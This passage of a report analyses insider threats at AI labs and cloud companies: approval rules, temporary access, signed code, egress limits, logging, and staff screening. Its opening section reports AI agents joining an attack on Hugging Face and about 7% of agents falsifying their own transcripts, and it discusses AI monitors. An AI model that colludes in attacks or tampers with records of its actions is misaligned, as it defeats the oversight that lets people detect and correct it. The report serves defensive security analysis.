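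The largest difference from human insiders is that a company may run thousands of copies of one model. If one copy misbehaves in a certain situation, the others probably will too, whereas a company learns little about its other engineers when one turns out to be disloyal. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on a message board for at least four hours before an attack began, and over 90% of them quickly joined in.

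A company that requires two approvals for a dangerous command could lose most of the benefit of the second approval if it replaces both approvers with copies of the same AI model. Suppose that each of two people would wrongly approve a bad request 5% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both approve it 0.25% of the time. Two copies of a model with the same 5% error rate may make the same mistakes when they receive the same information, and then both would approve a bad request close to 5% of the time.

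Being able to copy a model also helps the defender. A company can test a model in the same tempting situation a thousand times before giving it any access. It can also withdraw every copy at once, which has no equivalent for human employees. On July 25, OpenAI stopped all use and training of its persistent research model.

### AI that reads the logs

An insider could divert 1,000 chips in a large fleet unnoticed because nobody has time to review every job. An AI model might be able to review them all. It could read each job's code, compare it with the stated purpose and the owner's usual work, and pass the odd ones to a person. That would be better than monitoring total usage or electricity consumption.

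OpenAI says its models helped identify the employee in the recording case. It also says in its technical report that the monitoring it applies to its products would have flagged the Hugging Face attack as unsafe. Neither claim includes an estimate of how many honest employees the same system would flag.

METR's investigation provides figures, though for agents rather than staff. Its researchers had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. This was far too much text to read in six days, so they gave most of the reading to AI, mainly GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, and used about $400,000 worth of computing. They searched for agents that had falsified parts of their own transcripts and found 96, or about 7%. METR knows that it missed several others, including the agent that had started the message board, and describes its AI readers as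 "often-unreliable". The results also depended on how the researchers framed the question. They found clear interest in tampering with transcripts in at least 20% of agents, but earlier searches with looser criteria gave a figure closer to 50%.

That is still far more than three people could have found alone. The AI readers were also searching after the fact, with investigators who knew something had gone wrong and roughly when. A system that monitors a fleet every day has to find the one bad job among thousands of good ones without those clues.

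False alarms can make an AI monitor useless. Suppose a company runs 10,000 jobs a day and its monitor wrongly flags 1% of them. Staff would have to investigate 100 innocent jobs every day. At half an hour each, that is 50 hours of work, enough to occupy six or seven people full time, and a real diversion would be mixed in with the false alarms. If the rate were 0.01%, there would be one false alarm a day, which one person could check in half an hour.

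Academic results are hard to translate into rates like these. Much of the research on detecting insiders uses artificial logs created by CERT, a security centre at Carnegie Mellon University. In one widely used version, 70 of the 1,000 simulated employees are malicious. The share at a real lab is presumably far lower, and real researchers routinely change projects, work at odd hours and run strange experiments. A detector that works well on simulated office workers may flag half of these researchers. A company could get better figures by having a few trusted employees stage harmless diversions, then counting how many the monitor caught and how many other people it flagged in the same period.

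A better monitor would also not have helped much in several of the known cases, because the company received an alert but responded slowly or weakly. Google questioned Ding after its monitoring detected his uploads, but left his access in place. OpenAI's staff looked into the June alert and let the test continue. Companies could shorten the delay by letting AI suspend jobs or accounts by itself, but that would give one more agent the power to stop other people's work, and anyone who could influence that agent would share that power.

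## Technical limits on what privileged staff can do

Monitoring catches an insider only after the misuse has begun. Cloud companies and AI labs therefore also limit what any one account can do, so that a harmful command fails or needs a second person's approval. Nearly everything public about these limits comes from the companies that use them, which have an interest in looking secure. Outside auditors have published very little.

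Suppose a reliability engineer at an AI lab wants to run a private job on 1,000 chips for 30 days. The engineer's team has a quota of 256 chips, so the scheduler leaves the job in the queue. To run it, the engineer has to get the quota raised or find a way around the scheduler. The lab uses all the controls described below.

### Temporary access

In documentation from June 2024, Google describes replacing permanent administrator powers with "access on demand". An engineer who is eligible for a powerful role has to request it and give a business reason. If an authorised colleague approves, the software adds the engineer to the role, usually for less than a day, and then removes them. Google says such grants are "exceedingly rare" for its most sensitive roles and that someone reviews each one afterwards. It also ties technicians' access to machines to specific repair tasks, although a technician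 standing beside a machine can still unplug it.

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes a similar service called AccessManager, in which permissions for sensitive resources lapse unless someone renews them.

Granting privileged access only temporarily greatly reduces the number of accounts that have it at any time. If 200 engineers are eligible for a role and each needs it one day a month, about seven hold it on a given day. A thief who steals one of the other 193 passwords can do little with it without a colleague's approval.

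The weakness is that the effects of a command can outlast the permission to give it. If the engineer in the example obtained the administrator role for one day and raised the team's quota to 1,000, the quota would stay at 1,000 after the role expired. OpenAI partly addresses this by keeping the intended configuration of its infrastructure in files, which software reapplies with every change, usually several times a day. If the files include quotas, the team's quota would return to 256 within hours, though the scheduler might let a job that had already started keep its chips.

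Companies do not always apply these rules everywhere. A month after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which lists reducing "standing privileges" among the changes the company had just made to its research systems. Evidently, some accounts still had more permanent access than they needed two years after OpenAI described AccessManager.

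### Multi-party authorisation

Multi-party authorisation is a rule, enforced by software, that a sensitive action needs approval from at least one other person. Google gives an example from its own fleet, in which an engineer wants to stop a job running on Borg:

1. The engineer's command goes to an intermediary program, called a safe proxy, because the servers refuse direct connections except in emergencies.
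2. The proxy logs the command and checks that the engineer belongs to the administrators' group.
3. The proxy holds the command until someone from a separate group of lead administrators approves it.
4. The proxy runs the command and sends back the result.

A proxy can let harmless commands through without approval, such as listing how much computing power a service uses, and require approval for commands that delete files. At the Beijing company where an engineer deleted 89 terabytes of another department's work, such a proxy would have held the command until a colleague reviewed it.

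Approval works best when it covers one specific action. *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues in a book by Google engineers, points out that an approver can then be much more confident about what they are authorising. In the example, a request for the administrator role "to fix a scheduling fault" looks like any other request. A request to raise one team's quota from 256 chips to 1,000 makes the approver wonder what the chips are for. Approval of specific actions is the lab control most likely to stop the engineer.

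When AI labs describe using multi-party authorisation, it is mostly to protect model weights. OpenAI requires it for access to weight storage and for changes to the code that configures its infrastructure. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), an employee who needs the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request, and the permission then expires. An earlier Anthropic post, *Frontier Model Security*, recommended this arrangement for every system used to develop, train, host or deploy frontier models. The 2025 document does not state whether the arrangement also covers the scheduler and quotas, so it gives little indication of whether one employee could take a large number of chips.

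### How much a second person helps

If one employee in 1,000 is malicious and a single person can carry out a dangerous action, a randomly chosen employee has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being willing and able to do it. If a second person must approve, and only a malicious approver would agree, the chance falls to 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million.

That assumes every honest approver reads every request. If r is the share of requests that approvers accept without reading, and m is the share of malicious staff, then

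risk = m × [r + (1 − r) × m]

With m = 0.001 and r = 0.2, the risk is 0.001 × 0.2008, or about 1 in 5,000. The second approver therefore reduces the risk by a factor of only about five, compared with a thousand if r were zero. Reducing r to 1% would cut the risk to about 1 in 91,000. Careless approval adds more risk than the chance pairing of two malicious people until r falls to about 0.1%.

The result is worse if insiders can choose their approver. Suppose one colleague in five approves everything and the rest read carefully. An insider with ten possible approvers has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of having at least one careless colleague, and will probably know who it is after a few months. The risk is then almost back to 1 in 1,000. Software that assigns approvers at random would remove this choice.

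Collusion also breaks the assumption that the two people are independent. A malicious employee may recruit a friend, or an outside group may place two people on the same team. If a malicious employee has an accomplice among the approvers 1% of the time, the risk is at least 1 in 100,000, ten times the figure for two independent people. Random assignment helps here too, because the accomplice would rarely get the request.

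No public measurement of r appears to exist for any cloud company or AI lab. The best available evidence is the judgement of people who have run such systems. Barrett and colleagues warn that an engineer may feel unable to refuse a manager, a senior colleague or "someone standing over their desk", and that a system in which people can't say no "is of little value". They suggest letting approvers refer a request to a security team afterwards, and having someone independent audit some or all approvals.

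A company could measure r, the rate at which its staff approve improper requests, by planting such requests and counting the approvals. If staff approved none out of 100, the company could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below 3%. The test would be inexpensive, and publishing the result would be more useful than publishing another description of the approval system.

Audits and expiry dates work well together. If the lab made every quota increase expire after a day, the engineer would need 30 approvals to keep the job running for 30 days. If auditors checked one in ten approvals at random, there would be a 96% chance that they checked at least one of those 30. The approvals themselves would offer less protection than 30 independent checks, because someone who approved the increase yesterday will probably approve it again today.

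### Running only reviewed and signed code

An insider who can't give a dangerous command directly might try to put it in a program. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, explains how the company tries to prevent this:

1. An engineer writes or changes some code, and at least one other engineer reviews it.
2. A locked-down build system turns the code into a program. It also produces a signed certificate that records which source code went in and a digital fingerprint of the result.
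3. The engineer submits the program to Borg as a job. Its settings have also gone through review, so nobody can alter how the program behaves by changing an option at the last moment.
4. Borg's central controller checks the certificate against the rules for the service that the job belongs to. If the job passes, the controller gives it the credentials it needs to communicate with other services, and starts it.
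5. At least once a day, another program checks whether the jobs already running still follow the rules.

The fourth step applies even if the engineer has permission to run jobs for that service. Changes to the rules also need a review.

This check is a good defence against sabotage through altered programs, and it also stops crude diversion. Google Cloud's *Deploy only what you trust*, which introduced a similar product for customers, lists cryptocurrency mining software hidden in a program as one of the threats. But the check does not establish what a job is for, because a private training run could use the same reviewed code as an approved one with different data.

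Research code is often exempt from the check. Google says that human review before every run does not suit the "iterative development of machine learning code", where researchers may change a program many times a day. It uses "alternative controls" for such code but does not describe them. Services without sensitive data can have looser rules or none. Google limits the danger by separating its machines into pools, so that a job with no signature check and no sandbox can run only on development machines and can't share a machine with a sensitive service.

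The imaginary lab would probably have to make the same exception, since most of its work is experiments. The engineer's job would then either pass this check or not be subject to it.

### Servers that operators cannot log in to

A cloud company's staff could in principle read an AI lab's model weights from the memory of the machines the lab rents. On a conventional cloud server, an administrator can log in to the software that divides the machine among customers. Amazon says its Nitro System, which underlies all its modern rented servers, has no such login.

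Nitro moves storage, networking and management onto separate cards that Amazon designed. A security chip checks the server's built-in software at startup, and a very small program, the hypervisor, keeps customers apart. According to AWS, even the most privileged operator can do maintenance only through a limited set of requests, none of which can read customer data. Amazon vice president Liguori writes in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities* that the system has no equivalent of a "root" user, the all-powerful account on an ordinary server.

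Amazon paid the security firm NCC Group to review the Nitro System's design in late 2022 and early 2023. *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System* (Redford and Kuan, 2023), the French edition of the resulting report, found no gap in the design that would undermine Amazon's seven claims about it. This is the most detailed outside evidence on any of the controls in this section, but the reviewers only interviewed Nitro engineers and read documents, and did no hands-on testing. They state that they cannot vouch for the accuracy of what Amazon told them or confirm that the real system matches the design.

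The review also left out the hypervisor, the cards, physical security and a general assessment of the services that control the machines Amazon rents out. Those services matter most for diversion and large shutdowns, because they create and delete the machines. Amazon's claims are about reading customers' data, and an operator who can't read a machine's memory may still be able to switch the machine off.

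Redford and Kuan partly address this danger. Each operator's permissions expire quickly and have a quota on how many resources the operator can affect in a given period. Redford and Kuan judge that a malicious operator could do about as much damage as a small hardware failure. If the quotas work as Amazon described, they strongly limit sabotage through Nitro's own maintenance requests.

The report is less convincing when it argues that Amazon's staff have no reason to want customers' data and that everyone with authority has an incentive to prevent tampering, because an insider is someone for whom those incentives have failed. The report also doesn't support Amazon's strongest marketing. AWSInsider (2024) quotes Amazon's product page as promising a design "eliminating the possibility of human error and tampering", which no review of documents could establish.

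In a conference presentation, AWS (2026) cited a mathematical proof of correctness for its isolation technology and said its service terms now include the limits on operators' access. A proof is stronger evidence than a design review for the software it covers, but it doesn't cover the people and programs that control which machines exist. AWS also hired NCC Group to examine its managed version of the cluster software Kubernetes. AWS says customers who turn on audit logs can see every action its staff take through the cluster's interface.

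None of this would hinder the engineer in the example, who works for the customer. AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* says customers may need separate measures to keep their own staff out of sensitive machines.

### Encrypted processing on accelerators

Companies routinely encrypt files in storage and on the network, but a chip has to decrypt data before computing with it. Confidential computing keeps the data encrypted until it reaches a protected part of the machine. To get the decryption key, the machine has to produce a signed statement of its hardware and software. The data owner's key service compares the statement with a list of approved versions and releases the key only if it finds a match. If an administrator had changed the software to copy the model weights, the service would not release the key.

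Nvidia's data-centre GPUs have supported a form of this since the H100. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* proposed six security measures, including trusted computing for accelerators, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for "advanced AI"*. There is little public evidence of how widely labs use it to train or run models.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* describes related work on a different danger, that someone might secretly swap or alter the running model. By October 2026, Anthropic had built a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a particular set of weights. It had also begun signing all text its models produce internally, which had revealed one harmless fault.

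Encrypted processing protects weights from people who run the machines, but not from people who can get a new program onto the approved list. It doesn't stop diversion and may help to hide it, because a cloud company that can't look inside a rented machine can't check whether the lab approved the job running on it. Only the lab's own records would show that the engineer's job was private.

### Limits on outgoing data

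Model weights are large, so they are slow to copy over a restricted connection. In 2025, Anthropic described "preliminary" limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. It expected to lower the limits over time, until stealing the weights unnoticed became very difficult. Anthropic called the limits the most experimental of its new controls and did not publish the rates.

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Copying it out would take about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits a second, 28 hours at 10 megabytes a second, and almost 12 days at 1 megabyte a second. Limiting outgoing bandwidth therefore gives a security team time to notice the transfer and cut it off. OpenAI's approach in 2024 was to block all outgoing traffic except to destinations on an approved list. An insider might be able to use an approved destination, but a bandwidth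 limit would still slow the transfer.

Limits on transfer speed do little to prevent the theft of technical documents. The two thousand pages that Linwei Ding took from Google would be perhaps 6 megabytes as plain text, which would take six seconds to transfer under the slower of those two limits.

They also do not hinder most diversion. If the engineer's 1,000 chips ran a language model and produced 100,000 tokens a second, the text would be roughly 0.4 megabytes a second, well under either limit. If the engineer instead used the chips to train a new model, getting the finished weights out would be more difficult.

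### Logs that a separate team keeps

Every control above also leaves a record. By the time the job was running, the lab's logs would show the original request the quota blocked, the application for the administrator role, the stated reason, the approver's name, the quota change and the start of the job. The logs' value depends on who reads them and whether the engineer or a friend can alter them.

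Barrett and colleagues explain that at Google, an engineer's own team usually reviews uses of emergency access, because close colleagues can spot an action that looks normal to outsiders but makes no sense for that person's job. A central team looks for security breaches, since it can connect small oddities in different parts of the company. It may also set up alerts that few people know about. Having both teams is useful because close colleagues may be reluctant to suspect a friend.

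Keeping two copies of a log makes tampering easier to detect. Google records attempts to log in to a server both on the server and at a central gateway, so someone who erased one record would leave a mismatch. At Amazon, the Nitro team creates and manages the log of maintenance requests, according to Redford and Kuan. The operators whose requests are logged therefore don't control the log, but the engineers who build the system do.

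Google says that detection from logs "is inherently reactive and vulnerable to evasion". Anthropic aims to have central records of all its critical AI development by January 1, 2027, and to use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by staff and models. OpenAI already uses AI to monitor its agents and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. It has not announced an equivalent target for alerts about its employees.

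### Controls compared

How much each control hinders each harm is a matter of judgement, because nobody has published measurements.

| Control | Theft of knowledge | Theft of weights | Diversion | Sabotage | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary access | Little, as most staff can always read many documents | Strong | Partial | Partial | Effects that outlast the permission |
| Multi-party authorisation | Little | Strong | Strong above the quota, none within it | Strong for the commands it covers | Careless or colluding approvers |
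| Reviewed and signed code | Little | Partial | Weak for AI jobs | Strong | Exempt research code, emergency override |
| No operator login | Little | Strong against cloud staff | Little | Partial | The customer's own staff, the cloud company's control plane |
| Encrypted processing | Little | Strong against people who run the machines | None | Partial | People who approve the software |
| Limits on outgoing data | Little | Strong for large models | Little | None | People who set the limits |
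| Separate logs | Record only | Record only | Record only | Record only | Nobody reads them in time |

Most of these controls protect model weights, and only multi-party authorisation does much against a large diversion of computing capacity. Logging is the only control that applies when an employee runs a private job within their quota.

### Emergency access

Approval systems can break, and waiting for approval during an urgent outage can do serious harm. Companies therefore build ways around their own controls. Engineers call this "breakglass", after the glass over a fire alarm.

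Google's signed-code check has an emergency flag that lets a developer run unreviewed code. The developer has to give a reason, and the system keeps a snapshot of the code and notifies the central security team and the team responsible for the service. The engineer in the example could use the flag to run an unsigned program but not to raise the quota, and both teams would know within minutes that someone had used it.

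Google restricts access to its most critical services more tightly. Even in an emergency, another member of staff has to approve access, and Google says Borg uses its strictest settings for both approvals and signed code. The one exception is a failure that locks everybody out, including the people who could approve a repair. One person may then log in alone, using keys kept offline in tamper-resistant hardware, and the system records the whole session.

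Barrett and colleagues recommend that companies give emergency access only to the reliability team, restrict some of it to particular guarded rooms, monitor every use and test it regularly. They also warn that a knowledgeable insider can easily get around many session-recording tools. If a log records only that someone opened a privileged session, reviewers can't tell what that person did in it. If emergencies become routine, reviewers stop paying attention and staff start using emergency access for ordinary work.

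According to Redford and Kuan, Nitro has no emergency procedure for bypassing its protections. Amazon can do without one because it can abandon a faulty server and let the customer start again on another. A company can't abandon its central approval system in the same way, since losing it could stop repairs across the whole fleet.

### The people who administer the controls

Someone must be able to change the list of approvers, the rules for signed code and the limits on outgoing data. Companies usually apply the same controls to these changes as to any others. At Google, a change to a service's signed-code rules is a code change that needs review. Redford and Kuan report that Amazon also requires peer review for the settings that determine what each operator can do.

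This means an attack would take two malicious administrators instead of one, and the earlier calculation for approvers applies here too. It works less well in a small lab. If only three people understand the approval system, they routinely approve each other's changes, and any of them could probably predict which requests the others won't read closely.

Anthropic was unusually open about the limits of its technical controls. Its 2025 security standard, one of a graded series, was meant to protect model weights against ordinary employees. Anthropic did not claim that it would stop "sophisticated insiders", defined as people who have access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access, though they still had to go through two-party control. It also listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" as unfinished work. Vetting these staff may matter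 as much as software controls.

### What the controls cost

The companies that use these controls complain mostly that the controls slow people down. Barrett and colleagues mention the time staff spend waiting for approval and the extra work for developers, who have to learn the rules. Amazon's engineers occasionally find a fault they can't examine on the live server, so they have to recreate it on special test hardware with the customer's help.

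OpenAI has reported the greatest burden from such controls. It said in August 2026 that tightening its research systems had brought "great cost and delays". It had paused many research jobs after the Hugging Face attack, and a significant number were still waiting to move to more secure systems. Monitoring took about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models used. OpenAI made these changes mainly in response to AI agents, but isolation, fewer permanent privileges and better logs also restrict staff.

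Isolation can also use a lot of computing power. Google reports that running untrusted programs in a sandbox can reduce efficiency by a double-digit percentage. Sandboxes mainly slow ordinary processors, so accelerators may lose less. But a 10% loss on a cluster of 100,000 chips would equal 10,000 chips, ten times as many as the engineer in the example wanted to take. A company that cared only about stolen computing time might reasonably tolerate some theft. The case for the most expensive controls depends on preventing sabotage and the theft of weights, which can cost far more than the chips.

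Complete isolation is the most demanding option. In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that networks cut off from the outside world would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation slowed people's work, and it planned to move some systems that run models into isolated environments soon.

The most serious objection to approval rules is that they slow repairs, though the delay may cost less than expected. If a whole 100,000-chip cluster stood idle for ten extra minutes while an engineer looked for an approver, the lost time would be worth about $33,000 at $2 per chip-hour, compared with $1.4 million for the 30-day diversion. The same delay would cost a cloud company much more if all its customers were offline, so it needs people on call who can approve a repair at any hour.

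Google argues that automation makes systems both safer and faster to run. Its "Zero Touch" programme aims to have software make or check every change, except those made through audited emergency access. *Zero Touch Prod* (Czapiński and Wolafka, 2019) presents this as protection against both engineers who mistype the name of a cluster and engineers who want to bring a service down. Google estimates that the programme could have prevented or reduced the severity of about 13% of the outages it examined. Because these controls also prevent accidents, a company has a reason to pay for them even if it never has a malicious employee.

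The estimate is Google's own, and it does not show how much longer the remaining outages would last. *How Google SREs Modify Production Resources Securely & Safely* (Beekley, 2022) acknowledges that automation can't handle every case, especially during an incident. People are therefore likely to be left with the unusual and urgent problems, which give an approver the least time to read a request.

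## Screening and monitoring the people who hold access

Even with strict technical controls, some employees can approve requests, grant permissions or use a large quota. Companies therefore try to hire trustworthy people for these jobs and to notice if one of them becomes less trustworthy. How much effort this deserves depends partly on how often insiders cause harm, and AI companies have no good public figure for that.

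### How often insiders cause harm

CERT at Carnegie Mellon University holds the best-known collection of insider cases, described in its *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021). Since 2001, its researchers have gathered over 3,000 incidents in which a court convicted the insider or found them liable. The statistics in Carnegie Mellon's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2017) cover only US cases with public records, mostly from federal criminal courts, and exclude those that were dismissed or settled.

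The collection consists of court records, so it omits cases that never reached a court. It also doesn't cover honest employees, so it can't show what share of staff turn malicious.

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries. It uses anonymised records from almost a hundred organisations, including police forces, insurers and firms that investigate breaches. "Privilege misuse", its category for people who abuse legitimate access, made up 3% of the breaches, or about 660. The share was 7% in the 2025 edition and 8% in 2024. It can also fall because attacks by outsiders increase or because different organisations send in records, so the decline doesn't prove that staff have become more honest.

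In the same data, people inside the organisation played a part in 12% of breaches, down from 18% a year earlier, according to SpyCloud's *Top takeaways from the 2026 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026). Honest mistakes, such as sending a file to the wrong person, probably account for most of the gap between 3% and 12%. Neither figure is much use for estimating diversion, because Verizon counts a breach only when data reaches someone who shouldn't have it, and an employee who runs a private job on company chips may disclose nothing.

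Commercial surveys give much more alarming numbers. INSA, an American association of intelligence and defence contractors, cites a survey in which 83% of organisations had suffered an insider attack in the past year. Gardner and colleagues cite another, by the Ponemon Institute, in which 60% of organisations had at least twenty insider incidents a year and a malicious insider cost $756,760 on average. Companies that sell monitoring software often pay for such surveys, and organisations that have had insider incidents may be more likely to respond. Many surveys also count carelessness and stolen passwords as insider incidents, and a few huge losses can raise the average. These figures are therefore a poor basis for an AI lab's security budget.

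### Rare insiders and imperfect tests

If one employee in 1,000 is malicious, even a good test flags far more honest people than malicious ones, because the base rate (the share of all employees who are malicious) is so low.

The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) describes a hypothetical government agency that gives polygraph tests to 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies. A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily reactions while an examiner asks questions. If examiners set the test to catch 80% of the spies, 1,606 employees fail, but only 8 of them, about one in 200, are spies. Setting the test to fail fewer honest employees reduces the number of failures to 41, but only 2 of those are spies and the other 8 spies pass. The example assumes a more accurate polygraph than the research supports.

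An AI lab with a much better test would still have this problem. Suppose it has 5,000 staff, 5 of them malicious, and its test catches 90% of malicious people and wrongly flags 2% of honest ones:

malicious people flagged = 5 × 0.9 = 4.5

honest people flagged = 4,995 × 0.02 ≈ 99.9

The test flags about 104 people, of whom 4 or 5 are malicious. A flagged employee is 43 times as likely to be malicious as the average employee, but the chance is still only about 4%.

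| Hypothetical test | People tested | Malicious | Flagged | Malicious people among the flagged | Malicious people missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polygraph, set to catch spies | 10,000 | 10 | 1,606 | 8 | 2 |
| Polygraph, set to spare the honest | 10,000 | 10 | 41 | 2 | 8 |
| Lab's test | 5,000 | 5 | About 104 | 4 or 5 | 0 or 1 |
| Lab's test, then a second one for those flagged | 5,000 | 5 | About 6 | About 4 | About 1 |

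If the lab dismissed everyone the test flagged, it would lose about 100 honest employees to remove four or five malicious ones. It would do much better to use the result to decide whom to look at more closely. The last row of the table assumes the lab gives the 104 flagged people a second test with the same error rates, which leaves about 6, most of them malicious. This works only if the two tests make unrelated mistakes, and two interviewers who both distrust nervous people will tend to flag the same ones.

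The National Research Council found no serious research on combining screening methods. It recommended that agencies use a failed polygraph, if at all, only as a reason to investigate further. Doctors can often follow a crude test with a more accurate one, but no accurate follow-up test exists for spying.

Repeating the test produces more false alarms. If the lab tested everyone once a year and the errors were independent, it would flag about 10% of its honest staff, or 480 people, at least once in five years.

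Testing fewer people leaves fewer false alarms to investigate. If only 200 of the lab's staff could change quotas or approve access to weights, the same test would wrongly flag about four of them, and investigators could look into each case properly. The US Department of Energy, which runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, cut its polygraph programme from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

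Screening also makes other controls more effective. If it kept out half of the malicious people, the risk of a dangerous request getting past careless approvers would fall from about 1 in 5,000 in the earlier example to about 1 in 10,000.

### What polygraphs can and cannot do

The National Research Council based its estimates of polygraph accuracy on 57 studies, most of which used volunteers who were told to lie about a mock crime. It concluded that polygraphs can distinguish lies from truth about a specific event "well above chance, though well below perfection". Screening is harder because the examiner doesn't know what the person may have done and has to ask vague questions. Someone who once mentioned a project to a friend may not know how to answer such a question truthfully.

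A trained spy may also be able to beat a polygraph. IT World Canada mentions studies in which silently counting backwards changed the body's response to a question. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow, passed his tests.

Polygraphs can still frighten people into confessing, or into not applying for a job. That effect depends on people believing that the machine works. The National Research Council knew of no evidence that a real polygraph produces more confessions than a fake one that the person believes is real.

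US law bars most private employers, including most American AI labs, from giving staff polygraph tests, but it exempts government agencies. Before the law passed, an estimated 400,000 workers a year suffered consequences after wrongly failing a test, according to Senate testimony cited in Mother Jones' *Lie Detector Roulette* (2002). Lab employees who need a government clearance might still have to take a polygraph.

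### Background checks and clearances

According to Gekker and colleagues, a standard commercial background check covers only criminal records and past jobs. It is cheap and can expose a fraud conviction or a made-up work history, but it can't reveal a grievance that develops later or a foreign contact that was never recorded.

Even a perfect check at hiring would miss people who change later. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014), later developed into the book *Insider Threats*, collects failures at nuclear sites, armies, banks and other guarded organisations. In one case, Leonid Smirnov, a trusted employee who had worked at a Russian facility for many years, stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from it in 1992.

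Threats can also force loyal employees to help an attacker. In 2004, thieves in Northern Ireland kidnapped the families of two Northern Bank managers and forced the managers to help steal £26 million. The thieves coerced both because the vault took two managers to open. The same method could defeat multi-party authorisation at an AI lab, and background checks would not prevent it.

A government security clearance involves a much deeper investigation. Investigators examine the applicant's finances, foreign contacts and travel, drug use, mental health treatment, employment and social media. They look for past crimes and for weaknesses that someone could exploit, such as debts or a secret. Lying on the forms can itself be a crime.

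Gekker and colleagues want governments to help AI labs adapt the security clearance system, with several levels of clearance that determine who can reach model weights and other sensitive systems. One option is to extend formal clearances to researchers in sensitive jobs. Another is to borrow parts of the process, such as checks for links with foreign intelligence services, without granting a clearance. Formal clearances would also let governments share classified warnings with a lab's staff.

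The evidence for this proposal is mostly expert opinion. Gekker and colleagues asked more than 20 specialists to help rank security measures. Enhanced background checks came tenth for cost-effectiveness and did not reach the top ten for importance. The record of security clearances is also inconclusive. Ames held one and still betrayed his agency, but nobody can count the people whom the process rejected or deterred. Martin and Mercer, who favour this kind of security work, admit that many of its established practices have "only a limited basis in empirical evidence".

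### Remote hires under false identities

North Korean workers have obtained IT jobs at American companies with stolen identities and AI-generated photographs, usually to earn money for their government. A background check can make this fraud easier because it confirms the clean record of the person whose identity the applicant stole.

The scheme needs a local accomplice. The employer posts a laptop to what looks like the new employee's home, where the accomplice keeps it running, often beside many others in a "laptop farm". The worker controls the laptop from abroad, but the employer's logs show an American internet connection. In July 2025, a US judge sentenced Christina Chapman to eight and a half years in prison for running a laptop farm in Arizona. She had helped North Korean workers get jobs at more than 300 American companies.

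Job applicants can deceive security companies too. In 2024, KnowBe4, which trains companies' staff to recognise fraud, hired a software engineer after four video interviews and a clean background check. It discovered the deception when the new employee's laptop began loading malicious software almost as soon as it arrived.

A remote engineer at an AI lab could presumably get a normal researcher's quota and code access this way. Access to the scheduler or the weights would take longer, because companies usually give it to people they know. But someone who does good work for a year will often receive it, and these workers have a financial reason to keep their jobs.

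Identity is much easier to check than loyalty because it is a matter of fact. An employer can require new employees to come to an office to show their documents and pick up their laptop and security key. Very few honest people would fail this check. It would be inconvenient for a fully remote company, but a lab could easily require it before granting privileged access.

### Noticing changes after hiring

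Continuous re-checking helps keep background checks current. The US government used to wait years between investigations of people with clearances, but now runs automated searches of their criminal, financial and other records. Gekker and colleagues recommend that labs repeat their checks periodically and whenever someone's access changes significantly. This would reveal an arrest or a bankruptcy sooner, but it would also reveal debts and divorces among many people who will never betray anyone. There is little public evidence on how many insiders re-checking catches.

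Nuclear organisations go further with reliability programmes. In the United States, staff who work with nuclear weapons or weapons material undergo regular medical and psychological assessments, drug tests, supervisors' reviews and security checks. Managers can temporarily take people off sensitive work, for instance during an illness or a family crisis, so a false alarm does much less harm. An AI lab could similarly suspend an engineer's right to change quotas without affecting their salary or ordinary work.

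These programmes depend on staff reporting concerns about their colleagues, and often staff don't. Sharif Mobley, whom Yemen arrested in 2010 over suspected links to al-Qaeda, had worked at five American nuclear power plants. He had called non-Muslim colleagues "infidels" and warned fellow union members to look out if a holy war came. The rules required workers to report suspicious behaviour, but apparently none of those colleagues did.

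Bunn and Sagan explain a worse failure in the US Army. Major Nidal Hasan openly defended suicide bombers for years before he shot 13 people dead at Fort Hood, Texas, in 2009. Removing an officer took a lot of work, and Hasan's superiors knew he would soon transfer to another base. Some feared that disciplining a Muslim officer for his opinions would look like discrimination. His formal evaluations were all positive, and an official who read them concluded that his emails to a known extremist were research. Two offices of an FBI-led task force each thought the other was watching him.

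An AI company could easily repeat most of these mistakes on a smaller scale. A manager may move a difficult engineer to another team because that is easier than writing an honest review, and the new team may then give the engineer wider permissions.

In a CERT study of computer sabotage that Bunn and Sagan cite, 97% of the saboteurs had already worried a supervisor or colleague. But the study looked only at saboteurs, so it doesn't show how many honest employees also cause concern. If a lab has 5,000 staff, 5 of them malicious, and one honest employee in ten worries somebody over a few years, managers would have about 500 people to consider, of whom only about 5 would be malicious. The statistic is a good reason to follow up reports, but not to treat a colleague who causes concern as a likely saboteur.

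Software that compares an employee's activity with their usual pattern also produces false alarms, and too many of them can make people ignore real ones. In 2012, an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters cut their way to a building in Tennessee that held enough uranium for thousands of nuclear weapons. They set off several alarms, but a new system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the guards had largely stopped checking.

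Some monitoring is meant to find employees whom outsiders could blackmail. Verizon reports figures from NetClean, which sells software for detecting illegal images. Across almost 270,000 work computers, about 1 employee in 500 had opened extremist, exploitative or similarly compromising material. That would be ten people at a lab with 5,000 employees. Investigating them is reasonable if they hold powerful permissions. However, NetClean has a commercial interest in the result, and its figures don't measure how many such people have been blackmailed.

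### Administrators and the people who watch them

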